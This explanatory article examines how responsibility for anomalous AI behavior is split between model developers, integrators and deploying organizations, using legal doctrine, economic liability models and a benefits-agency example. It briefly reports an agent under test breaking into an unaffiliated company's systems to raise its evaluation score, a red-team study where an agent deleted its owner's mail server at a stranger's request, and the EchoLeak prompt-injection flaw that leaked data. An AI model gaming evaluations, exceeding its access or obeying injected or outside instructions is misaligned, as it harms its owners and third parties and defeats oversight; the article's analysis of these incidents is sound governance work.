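# Dividing responsibility for anomalous AI behavior between developers and deploying organizations

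## What anomalous behavior is and who controls what

Responsibility for anomalous AI behavior concerns who must act, and who must pay, when an AI system does something nobody intended. The question arises because organizations rarely build the AI they use. A tax office or a bank usually buys a finished product from one company, which built it on a model trained by another. Each of the three controls and sees only part of the result. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives this spread of responsibility as one reason it remains uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, and the difficulty of tracing a harm to a particular design choice as another.

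Anomalous behavior became riskier when companies began selling agents, AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as changing a database record or making a payment. If a chatbot drafts a wrong letter, a clerk may catch the error before the letter goes out, but an agent can send it before anyone checks.

### What counts as anomalous

Anomalous behavior is conduct of an AI system that departs from what its documentation, its specification or its user's instructions gave reason to expect. The same act can therefore be anomalous in one organization and routine in another. Deleting old files is routine for an agent whose manual describes a clean-up function, but anomalous if the buyer ordered a read-only assistant. When a supplier documents little, buyers have little basis for judging whether behavior is anomalous. Bengio and colleagues use a related concept, reliability, meaning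 how far a system functions as its developer or user intended. But developers and users can intend different things, and a written specification at least gives both of them a text to refer to.

Expected behavior is harder to specify for agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, which the user hands to the agent. The user then has to expect some surprising choices, so surprise alone doesn't make an agent's behavior anomalous. The behavior is anomalous only if it breaches a limit stated in the documents or instructions, or one that a fair reader would have inferred from them.

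Misuse differs from anomalous behavior in that a person directs the system toward a harmful end and the system complies, as when a fraudster has an agent forge medical letters.

Ordinary error differs from anomalous behavior, provided the supplier disclosed how often to expect it. If a vendor states that its software misreads two forms in a hundred, the buyer has accepted that error rate. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides, whose maker chose the distribution of outcomes but no single roll. In these terms, an anomaly is evidence that the distribution differs from the one the vendor described. For example, the misreadings might rise to ten in a hundred, or they might all involve forms from one hospital. A single bad output can seldom show this, so someone has to count errors across many outputs.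 The published rate may also be wrong from the start, since Bengio and colleagues report that results on standard tests do not reliably predict behavior in real use.

For the people using a system, anomalous behavior is hardest to distinguish from an outside attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker redirects the agent by hiding instructions in a web page, email or database that it will read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data without the user doing anything. To the office whose data leaks, an attack and an anomaly can look identical for days. Whoever monitors the system therefore has to watch for both, and the distinction starts to matter when the parties work out repairs and payment. Harm to an outsider does not by itself prove an attack. Hilbert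 recounts how an agent under test, with its safety filters deliberately disabled, broke into an unaffiliated company's systems to score higher on its evaluation.

### The chain from developer to deploying organization

The developer trains the AI model and controls its updates and its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. The integrator builds a product or agent on someone else's model and sells or installs it. The deploying organization, an agency or firm, uses the system and sets its tasks and permissions. Reed and colleagues use the term "recipient" for a person who is affected by the system but had no part in producing those effects.

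Real chains are often longer. The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) also lists platform providers, end users, and companies that supply the tools an agent calls. One organization can hold several roles. For example, an agency that builds its own agent on a purchased model is both integrator and deploying organization.

The meaning of "deployer" varies between sources. Reed and colleagues use it for the integrator. In the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, the deployer is the organization that uses the system, and companies further up the supply chain are "providers". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) follows the Act and distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers.

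The table shows the usual position when the developer runs the model on its own servers and the others reach it over the internet.

| | Developer | Integrator | Deploying organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Controls and sees both | Sees only what the developer discloses | Sees only what the developer discloses |
| Model updates | Decides their content and timing; holds the change log | Can sometimes choose the version; can retest its product | Often learns of an update late, or from changed behavior |
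| System instructions (standing text that defines the agent's role and limits) | Trains the model to follow them; may add general rules | Writes them, along with the surrounding code | May add its own; may not see the integrator's |
| Permissions and connected tools | Trains the model to use tools; seldom knows which ones a customer connects | Builds the connections and sets the defaults | Grants, narrows and revokes access to its own records and accounts |
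| Usage logs | Sees what enters and leaves the model, unless the contract rules out storage | Sees the product's own logs | Sees its own records, plus any logs the integrator shares |
| Knowledge of the task | General | Knows the type of use | Knows the rules, the cases and the cost of a mistake |
| Power to switch off | Can withdraw a model version or close an account | Can disable the product or undo its own changes | Can revoke access and return to manual work, if it still has the staff |

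Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets an integrator or deploying organization run a copy and control when it changes. This keeps the model stable, but the developer can no longer see the logs or switch the copy off.

No party in the table has a full column. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay invisible to the organization at the end of the supply chain. A supplier may know of the risk and keep it confidential, or it may have created the risk without knowing it. The risk may also arise only from the way several suppliers' parts interact, and so first appear in use.

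The row for logs does not show how long they are kept. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, a large developer, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policy. Approved customers of Anthropic and of OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. If a fault is discovered only when people win their appeals three months later, the best record of it may already have been deleted or may never have been stored.

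IMDA holds that organizations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that software suppliers have in some settings pushed risk management onto their users, which undermines it when the party responsible for a risk lacks practical control over it. IMDA's answer is that a deploying organization can demand disclosures and logs of tool calls, and if a supplier will not provide them, it can keep the agent away from sensitive data or build its own controls. The row on permissions shows that this is a real power, but it works less well when the organization bought the agent for a task that requires the risky permission, such as closing files.

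### Three origins, and one case that combines them

An anomaly can originate in the model, in the integration or in the conditions of use. Ezell and colleagues group the causes of incidents slightly differently. Their "system factors" include training data and learning methods as well as system instructions and scaffolding, the code that links a model to its tools. Their "contextual factors" are the task, the tools and the information that the agent encounters in use. Dividing the system factors by who does the work separates the model from the integration, which gives the three origins. Ezell and colleagues also track what they call cognitive errors, such as overlooking a crucial input, but these are the last step before the harm and have earlier causes.

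An anomaly can begin in the model, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI tentatively attributed this to the combined effect of several training changes that had each looked beneficial. An anomaly can also come from the integration. In May 2025, a change to the system instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. (xAI had also trained the model, so it was both developer and deployer.) Conditions of use can cause anomalies too. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that looks up each caller's order history. When the database limits the number of requests, the agent cannot fetch the history and gives generic advice instead, though nobody has changed the model or its instructions.

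An invented case shows how the origins can combine. A benefits agency buys an agent to clear its backlog. The agent reads the documents claimants upload and closes a claim when required evidence is missing and the claimant has not answered a reminder. According to the manual, any document the agent cannot read goes to a caseworker, and for five months that is what happens.

Then the developer updates the model. It trained the new version to finish tasks with fewer interruptions, which most customers wanted, and the new version tends to treat an illegible document as a missing one. The integrator's system instructions do not mention illegible documents, because the old model had always passed them on without being told to, and the integrator accepts the update without rerunning its tests. Meanwhile, the agency has started to accept phone photographs, many of them blurred, in place of scans,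 and has dropped the caseworker's sign-off on closures to save time. Claimants ignore the reminders because they have already sent the document, and in three weeks the agent closes 1,200 valid claims.

The old model would have passed the photographs to a caseworker. One more line in the instructions would probably have had the same effect, and a caseworker signing off on closures would have caught many of the mistakes. For those three weeks, nobody sees anything alarming. The developer sees normal traffic, the integrator sees jobs finishing faster, and the agency's managers see the smaller backlog they paid for.

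Hilbert would say that the trail of human decisions is nonetheless complete, because every layer of an AI system, from the training objective to supervision in use, reflects someone's deliberate choice. In his account, responsibility depends on how specific the choice was and how foreseeable the harm was. Reed and colleagues are more doubtful, because holding people responsible normally presupposes that they could foresee and control the risk, and autonomous systems weaken both abilities. The two views are close, since Hilbert also recognizes limits to assigning responsibility. His method produces a good list of decisions to examine, such as the training goal, the skipped tests and the dropped sign-off, but he says that how to divide responsibility among many contributors is still an unsolved gap. He names another gap that fits this case exactly. Product liability depends on whether a product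 was defective when it left the maker, and this agent worked on the day it was delivered.

### Four duties

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents working email accounts and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. One agent deleted its owner's mail server at someone else's request. The fault could lie with the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the programmers whose framework gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, or the company that trained a model susceptible to such pressure. Shapira and colleagues leave the question open. It is hard to answer partly because "responsibility" covers at least four duties, which require different things of whoever bears them.

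Detecting an anomaly requires knowledge of the task. Only the agency can tell a valid claim from an abandoned one, but the developer might notice the same shift in behavior across many customers before any of them does.

Reporting means telling people who can act on the problem. The agency has to tell the integrator, and the integrator has to tell the developer. Other agencies running the same product also need to know, and in some places a regulator does too.

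The duty to correct the behavior is divided further, because each party controls a different part of the system. The agency can restore the sign-off within the hour and reopen the claims. The integrator can rewrite the instructions, but only the developer can change the model. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that, for some risks, repairing the model is more reliable than asking every downstream company to add its own overlapping safeguard.

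Paying requires money or insurance, and a legal reason to pay. The duty to pay can fall on a party that did none of the other three things, and sometimes it should, since the prospect of paying may be what makes a company test its updates. But the duties affect one another. If the agency must bear the whole loss as soon as it admits to one, it has a reason not to look very hard for losses. And if the party that pays could not have corrected the fault, the payment compensates the claimants but does little to prevent further harm.

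### The legal terms

Negligence makes people liable only for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under the test in *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), a claimant must show, among other things, a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. The claimants in the benefits case would have to argue that a careful integrator reruns its tests after an update, or that a careful agency keeps the sign-off. A claim against the developer would be harder to prove because, as Herbosch stresses, developers cannot fully anticipate what their systems will do.

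Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. The claimant still has to prove the harm and its cause, but a flawless testing record is not a defense. Parts of product liability law work this way.

The other two terms come from contracts. A warranty is a promise about a product's condition or performance, with a remedy if the promise proves false. If the integrator had warranted that every illegible document would reach a caseworker, the agency would need to show only that some did not, without having to prove carelessness. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or claims against it. If the integrator had indemnified the agency, it would reimburse the agency when the claimants sued.

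The claimants signed nothing, so neither promise binds them. Where the law imposes joint and several liability, they may collect the whole loss from any one responsible party. They will most likely choose the agency because it is the only one they have heard of. The agency can then seek contribution from the others. If the integrator has gone bankrupt by then, its indemnity may be worth very little.

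## Choosing a division that rewards prevention: the economic models

How the agency, the integrator and the developer divide the bill may matter a great deal to future claimants, though not to those already paid, because a company that expects to pay for a failure has a reason to spend money on preventing it. Economists have studied this effect of liability since the 1960s, mostly in road accidents and factory pollution. A few have recently modeled AI suppliers and their customers.

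### The least-cost avoider

One long-standing proposal puts the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given harm most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, made the case for it in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A court following this principle makes that party pay whether or not it behaved badly, so preventing the next such harm should cost it less than paying for the damage.

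The principle gives a clear answer when one precaution costs far less than the rest. In the benefits case, the integrator could probably have rerun its tests after the update for much less than the agency would spend on having a caseworker review every closure. But often two parties can each take a precaution, and both precautions are worth taking. Suppose a failure of an AI system would cost outsiders $1,000,000 and, with no precautions, has a 10% chance of happening each year. The developer can test the system for $25,000 a year, and the deploying organization can monitor it for $20,000 a year. (To keep the arithmetic short, the developer here is also the integrator.) The expected harm is the chance of failure multiplied by its cost.

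| Precautions | Chance of failure | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Developer tests | 6% | $60,000 | $25,000 | $85,000 |
| Deploying organization monitors | 7% | $70,000 | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| Both | 3% | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |

Testing by the developer costs $25,000 and removes $40,000 of expected harm, while monitoring by the deploying organization costs $20,000 and removes $30,000. Testing prevents more harm per dollar, so the developer is the least-cost avoider even though monitoring is cheaper. But if a court puts the whole loss on the developer, the developer will test and the deploying organization won't monitor, leaving the total cost of precautions and expected harm $10,000 above the lowest achievable.

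### What each rule produces

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzes accidents that two parties can both help prevent. The parties are usually an injurer and a victim, but the reasoning also applies to two companies as long as they fully compensate outsiders. Each party minimizes the total of what it spends on precautions and what it expects to pay in damages, given what the other is doing.

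If the developer alone is liable, it expects to pay $100,000 without testing and $85,000 with it, so it tests. The deploying organization spends nothing on monitoring because it pays nothing when the system fails. If the deploying organization alone is liable, it monitors, the developer skips the tests, and the total cost is $90,000.

An equal split of damages gives the worst result, although it sounds fair. Testing costs the developer $25,000 but saves it only $20,000, half of the $40,000 total saving. Monitoring costs the deploying organization $20,000 but saves it only $15,000, half of the $30,000 total saving. Neither acts, so the total cost returns to $100,000. No other percentage split would get both to act. The developer would have to bear at least 62.5% of the loss for testing to pay, and the deploying organization at least two-thirds for monitoring to pay, which adds up to more than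 the whole loss.

A conditional rule does better. It makes the developer liable unless the deploying organization failed to monitor, in which case the deploying organization bears the loss. Monitoring costs that organization $20,000 and spares it an expected loss of at least $60,000, so it monitors whether or not the developer tests. Knowing this, the developer expects to pay $70,000 if it skips the tests and $55,000 if it runs them, so it tests too, and the total expected cost falls to $75,000. The reverse rule, which makes the deploying organization liable unless the developer failed to test, leads to the same precautions but changes how much each side pays.

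| Who pays for the harm | Developer's bill | Deploying organization's bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $85,000 | $0 | $85,000 |
| Deploying organization | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Half each | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer, unless the other failed to monitor | $55,000 | $20,000 | $75,000 |
| Deploying organization, unless the other failed to test | $25,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |

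Both conditional rules work because one party can escape liability by taking care, and the other, expecting it to do so, faces all of the remaining loss. When the customer is the party that can escape, the rule rewards the developer's care only while the developer believes the customer is being careful. In the benefits case, the agency had already dropped its sign-off to save time. A supplier who expected that would also expect the agency to bear the loss, and would have little reason to test.

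Risk also depends on the amount of use, not just the level of care. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The driver may steer perfectly and still endanger more pedestrians, and few courts would call the choice of route careless. Similarly, an agency that monitors its agent properly can give it five times as many cases, and under the first conditional rule the developer bears the extra expected harm. The developer can respond by charging per case if it knows roughly how much risk each case adds.

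### Bargaining, and what gets in its way

The table leaves out any bargaining between the two companies, although they have a contract with each other. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the cheapest arrangement whichever of them the law first makes liable for the loss.

In the example, when the developer is liable, monitoring would save it $30,000 and cost the customer $20,000, so any fee between those amounts leaves both better off. When the customer is liable, it gains by paying anything up to $40,000 extra for a tested system, and the developer gains by accepting anything over $25,000. Under the equal split, they don't need a payment, because if both take precautions, the developer's cost falls from $50,000 to $40,000 and the customer's from $50,000 to $35,000. They do need an enforceable agreement, since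 each would do better still if only the other took precautions. In each case the combined cost comes to $75,000, and the legal rule affects only how the two parties divide it.

Real bargaining falls short of this, first because effort is hard to see. A developer that pays its customer $25,000 to monitor cannot easily tell whether anyone reads the alerts. A failure is weak evidence that the customer neglected monitoring, since the chance of one is 3% with monitoring and 6% without. The developer could instead pay a bonus for every year without a failure. But monitoring raises the chance of a clean year by only three percentage points, so the bonus would have to be about $667,000 to make monitoring worth its $20,000 cost to the customer. A bonus that large in effect puts two-thirds of the loss back on the customer, leaving the developer too small a share to make testing worthwhile. With records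 of who reviewed which cases, the developer could pay for the monitoring directly.

The victims also take no part in the negotiation. People whose benefits stop may never learn that software closed their file, and many who do learn it will not sue. If claims recover only a quarter of the $100,000 in expected annual harm, the two companies together expect to pay $25,000 a year without any precautions. Testing alone would cost the same amount, so even if the companies bargain perfectly, they can agree to do nothing and leave the expected harm to outsiders unchanged.

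Unclear standards of care cause a different problem, because the first conditional rule requires courts to decide whether the deploying organization monitored well enough. If courts wrongly fault careful monitoring in more than 37.5% of cases, the developer escapes liability so often that testing is no longer worth the expense. If they accept a token glance at the logs in more than two-thirds of cases, the deploying organization has no reason to do more. The rule can therefore work despite a fair number of court errors, but not if nobody can predict the standard. Uncertainty can also lead organizations to buy whatever monitoring looks best in court.

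### When a party cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has, which weakens liability as an incentive even when courts make no mistakes. Suppose the developer alone is liable but has only $500,000 in assets. Testing would lower the chance of failure by four percentage points, which is worth $20,000 to a firm that can lose at most $500,000. The test costs $25,000, so the firm skips it. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Insurance can increase the amount a small firm is able to pay.

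Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier studied a version of this problem in 2005, asking whether a manufacturer should pay when a user of its product harms somebody else. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) summarizes their answer. Making the user solely liable works best if users can pay in full and everyone can observe how much the manufacturer invests in safety. A user facing the whole loss will pay more for a safer product, so the manufacturer recovers its investment through the price. If users cannot pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. For a $1,000,000 loss, a deploying organization with only $400,000 would pay that amount and the developer would pay the other $600,000. Together they would again face the whole loss when they negotiate a price.

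However, a manufacturer's backing is limited by its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety program costs $10 million and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%. Counting the full damage, the comprehensive program is best, with an expected total cost of $400 million against about $2 billion for the basic one. But the developer can lose no more than $5 billion. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $60 million with the basic program, $75 million with the advanced and $205 million with the comprehensive, so it chooses the basic one.

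Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better here because a firm that takes reasonable care can escape liability, so it has something to gain from each further precaution. The figures only partly support this. If courts treat the advanced program as reasonable care, the firm will adopt it, since $50 million with no liability is better than $60 million under the basic program. If courts demand the comprehensive program, the firm will stay with the basic one, since $60 million is less than $200 million. A standard of care that costs more to meet than the firm stands to lose can therefore make it less careful, at least if it thinks only about money.

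Ramakrishnan points out that after a catastrophe, while the lawsuits are pending, a developer facing ruin has a reason to take further gambles. A gamble that succeeds might keep it in business, and one that fails would add little to a bill it already cannot pay.

### When customers cannot see how good the system is

Hay and Spier's result depends on users seeing how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. De Chiara and colleagues drop that assumption because developers seldom disclose the details of their training data and methods. In their model, an expert, such as a doctor or a lawyer, chooses between a safe course and a risky one that pays the expert more but may harm a client. An AI system recommends one of the two. With some probability, the system relies on exact information and is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, producing a plausible output from false information, and its recommendation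 is no better than chance. The expert can pay to check the output, but a check catches only some hallucinations. Harming a client also damages the expert's reputation, whoever pays the compensation.

A liable expert checks the system's recommendation when checking is worth the cost. With De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative values, their formulas imply that this expert checks a recommendation to take the risky course when the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range the expert takes the safe course, and above it the expert follows the system without checking. If the developer is liable instead, the same expert never checks.

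Under expert liability, the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it cannot charge more for an improvement that customers cannot see and does not pay for the errors. Developer liability gives it a reason to invest. De Chiara and colleagues find that expert liability can be the better rule only if it leads to checking that is worth its cost. Once the underlying technology is accurate enough, developer liability always does better, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

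They also find that experts who fear for their reputation may check too much under developer liability, or refuse to use the system because they know they would not bother to check it. When better checking catches more errors, the developer faces fewer claims and may cut its spending on accuracy too much.

De Chiara and colleagues also examine a conditional rule much like the one that reached $75,000 above. The expert is liable unless they checked the output, in which case the developer pays. They find that this rule leads to too much checking, because a check shifts liability as well as catching errors. In the worked example, suppose a better model lowers the chance of failure to 3% with testing alone, and monitoring would reduce it only to 2%. Monitoring would then cost $20,000 and prevent $10,000 of expected harm. The deploying organization will still monitor, because otherwise it would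 face an expected loss of $30,000. But in the model of De Chiara and colleagues, if the system is accurate enough, experts stop checking even though this leaves them liable, and the developer, who no longer pays for anything, stops investing.

The rule is also hard to administer. The expert has to prove that the check took place and, where reputation is a weak restraint, that it revealed no error. Without the second requirement, an expert could find a hallucination, follow the recommendation anyway, and leave the developer to pay.

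These findings fit some AI products better than others. The model has one seller and no integrator, ignores inability to pay, and lets the expert check before anything happens. When an agent closes files by itself, the expert can't check first unless the deploying organization has built in an approval step. For agents, then, a rule that rewards checking has to reward building and staffing that step.

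### When liability passes through the price

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) seems to contradict all this. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. At first, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. If a regulator moves part of that cost to the provider and the firms pay by the amount of text processed, safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same. The provider simply raises its fees to pass the new liability on to the firms.

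This is Coase's result again. It holds because, in that version of the model, the provider and each firm negotiate over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee, and the firm already knows what the provider has invested. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the buyer cannot observe the developer's investment, so the choice of rule matters. In a real purchase, the importance of the legal rule therefore depends on how much of the developer's safety work the buyer can verify. If the buyer can verify a great deal, the contract can correct a poor rule, but a buyer who must take the developer's word depends much more on where the law puts the loss.

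Tsoy distinguishes splitting an existing liability from creating a new one. New liability gives both sides more reason to invest, but it also makes the product less profitable, which reduces investment. The first effect is larger if safety work can remove most of the cost of accidents.

Even without any change in liability, the provider in Tsoy's model may invest too little in safety, because it recovers through fees only part of what that work is worth to the firms. Competition, by contrast, leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. The model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. It also assumes that the firms are alike and that AI does not drive any of them out of business.

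The provider's work benefits every customer at once, which the two-party example doesn't show. Suppose twenty organizations buy the same system, each with the risks in the first table. One round of testing still costs $25,000 but now prevents $800,000 of expected harm, while each organization still has to pay $20,000 for its own monitoring. The developer will test even if it bears only 4% of each loss. A plain split, such as 30% to the developer and 70% to the customer, now works without a court having to judge anyone's care. This reasoning applies only to faults that all the customers share, not to a fault that arises from one agency's blurred photographs. Tsoy, too, assumes that a provider's safety data helps a firm less than data the firm has collected for its own task.

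Regulators can also impose a minimum level of safety directly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one provider and one downstream firm. It shows that a weak standard that binds only the downstream firm can leave the product less safe than no standard would, because the provider does less and relies on the firm to reach the minimum. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for either the provider or the downstream firms never lowers total safety investment, though a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Neither result comes from data on real firms, so the backfiring effect is best read as a warning about setting a low standard for downstream firms and none for providers.

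### Where experts place responsibility

No experiment has compared these rules on real AI suppliers, but there is a large survey of expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasons in between. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and rated from 1 to 5 how responsible different groups were for addressing them. Developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies typically received a 4 or a 5. Members of the public affected by AI typically received a 2 or a 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

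Several experts gave reasons similar to Calabresi's. One compared developers to social media platforms and called the platforms "the best point of intervention". Still, the ratings don't show that making developers pay would prevent more harm. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, capability and causal influence, and a party can have all three without being the right one to bear every loss. Their list also includes risks such as weapons development and the concentration of power, which a benefits agency could do little about. For a badly configured permission or a missing sign-off, the ranking might be quite different.

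### When looking for faults creates evidence

All of these models treat testing as something that lowers risk and costs money, but testing also produces documents. Ramakrishnan argues that liability can therefore create a perverse incentive not to test. A company that investigates its product may create evidence that the product caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of toxic substances have long faced the same incentive, but regulators can compel them to test. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for AI, even though society depends on developers to discover what their models might do.

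In the worked example, when the developer alone is liable, testing lowers its expected bill by $15,000 and leaves a 6% chance of failure. If having a test report in the files would add more than $250,000 to the damages after a failure, the developer does better by not testing.

Ramakrishnan argues that replacing negligence with strict liability would not remove the problem. Victims would still have to prove that the product caused the harm, and evidence of causation would become more dangerous to the company. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If criminals later use the published model in a cyberattack, victims will struggle to show which model was used, whereas a model running on the developer's own servers would leave logs. Publishing the weights would therefore carry less legal risk for the developer, even though it is the more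 dangerous kind of release. Under negligence, a court could at least treat the decision to publish as careless.

The reply is that testing also protects a company. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) made this case two years earlier in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. A developer that takes substantial precautions is less likely to cause an injury, and less likely to be found negligent if it does. They already regarded liability as a supplement to regulation, partly because no company can pay for a large enough catastrophe. Both sides treat testing as important in an early lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, which Ramakrishnan describes. OpenAI's defense cites the safety testing it did before releasing the model, while the complaint uses rushed testing as evidence against the company, alleging that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

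That reply is strongest for tests that competitors routinely run, because a missing test is easy to notice. It is weaker for investigations that nobody expects, such as following up a strange result seen once. Those investigations are the most likely to uncover an undocumented anomaly.

Legislatures could make it more expensive for developers not to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harms they cause, or that do not employ independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers might be personally liable if the developer had not employed such investigators. In the worked example, a surcharge of $300,000 on a developer that had not tested would make testing worthwhile even if the test report added up to $750,000 to its damages. Ramakrishnan doubts that such measures can fully offset the incentive not to investigate,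 especially for harms large enough to bankrupt the company. He prefers a legal duty to investigate risks before they cause harm, with government officials or independent experts empowered to check compliance.

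## What the law does when no contract settles it: product liability

Unless a legislature adopts one of the rules compared above, courts have to decide cases like the benefits agency's under existing law. A victim who has no contract with a product's maker can sue it mainly through product liability. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces this to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early 20th-century case about a defective car. Before that case, only the dealership could sue the manufacturer, because only the dealership had a contract with it. Afterwards, the driver or an injured pedestrian could sue too.

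### Three kinds of defect

In the United States, a product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack that makes a glass bottle explode, and the maker is strictly liable for it. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit has it. According to Sharkey, most courts decide design claims by weighing the product's risks against its benefits, and a few also require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that isn't obvious, and courts also judge these claims by what was reasonable.

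An AI model can have something like a manufacturing defect. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers caused its Claude models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The weights were as the company intended, but the company ran them incorrectly. The fault in the benefits case, by contrast, is a learned tendency. The updated model treats illegible documents as missing for every customer, because they all use the same weights. No copy differs from the others as a cracked bottle does. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) accordingly finds that lawyers usually classify harmful AI outputs as design defects, which takes them out of strict liability.

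Herbosch argues that when poor training data makes an agent perform badly, that is the functional equivalent of a manufacturing defect, and the developer should be strictly liable. A broader rule could treat the developer's published specification of how the model should behave as the blueprint, so that any tendency in breach of it is a manufacturing defect. But developers would then have a reason to publish vague specifications, which would make it harder for buyers to tell what is anomalous. Herbosch's version avoids this problem but invites disputes about which data counts as poor.

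Under the ordinary design test, the claimants in the benefits case have an unusually good alternative design to cite, since the previous version of the model passed illegible documents to a caseworker. The developer would answer that the new version does most jobs better and that the product must be judged as a whole. The claimants need to show that the developer could have kept the improvement without the tendency, and only the developer can run the experiment that would test this. The claim against the integrator is easier to make because its product lacked one line of instructions that would have cost almost nothing to add.

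A warning claim depends on what the maker knew or should have known. Sharkey stresses that the duty to warn continues after the sale, so a developer can't ignore what customers discover later, even if it tested its model before release. Whether the developer need only warn an expert buyer, such as the integrator, depends on doctrines related to the learned-intermediary rule, which lets a drug maker warn the prescribing doctor instead of the patient.

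### Whether software is a product, and who made it

All three claims require a product. American courts have traditionally distinguished products from services and looked for something tangible. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) involved a government's use of software. New Jersey judges consulted a risk score, developed by a private foundation, when deciding whom to release before trial. After a released defendant allegedly murdered a man, the victim's mother sued the foundation. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product, because the foundation hadn't distributed it commercially and because it was information and guidance, not something tangible or close to it.

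A later case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, went the other way. A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling. Sharkey would stop asking whether AI is tangible and treat it as a product because it can cause grave harm on a massive scale. That test easily covers a model with millions of users, but it is less clear that it covers an agent that closes files for one agency.

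The judge in *Garcia* also kept Google in the case as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. Under the usual American rule, a component maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. A developer that only sells access is therefore less exposed to liability than one whose engineers help the integrator. This gives developers a reason to withhold help even when the integrator most needs advice about how the model behaves.

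Sharkey thinks the developer's duties can extend to what others add. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that makers of bare-metal equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others installed later. By analogy, the maker of an image generator might have to act once it learns that users are retraining it on abusive material. The decision is narrower than the analogy, though. It applied maritime law and covered only equipment that required the dangerous part, whereas a language model doesn't require badly written instructions.

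### How a deploying organization becomes liable

A deploying organization that retrains a model on its own files, or gives an agent a job its supplier never foresaw, may be treated as the maker of the altered product and have to answer for it. A firm that supplies a chatbot to customers under its own name takes on a seller's liability, and in many American states everyone in the chain of sale is strictly liable for a defective product.

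Employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. The analogy is incomplete, because an employer's liability normally rests on a wrong by the employee, and software cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense. A court has to find fault in the organization's own conduct or treat the output as the organization's own statement. A Canadian tribunal took the second approach in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline as responsible for the chatbot as for the rest of its website.

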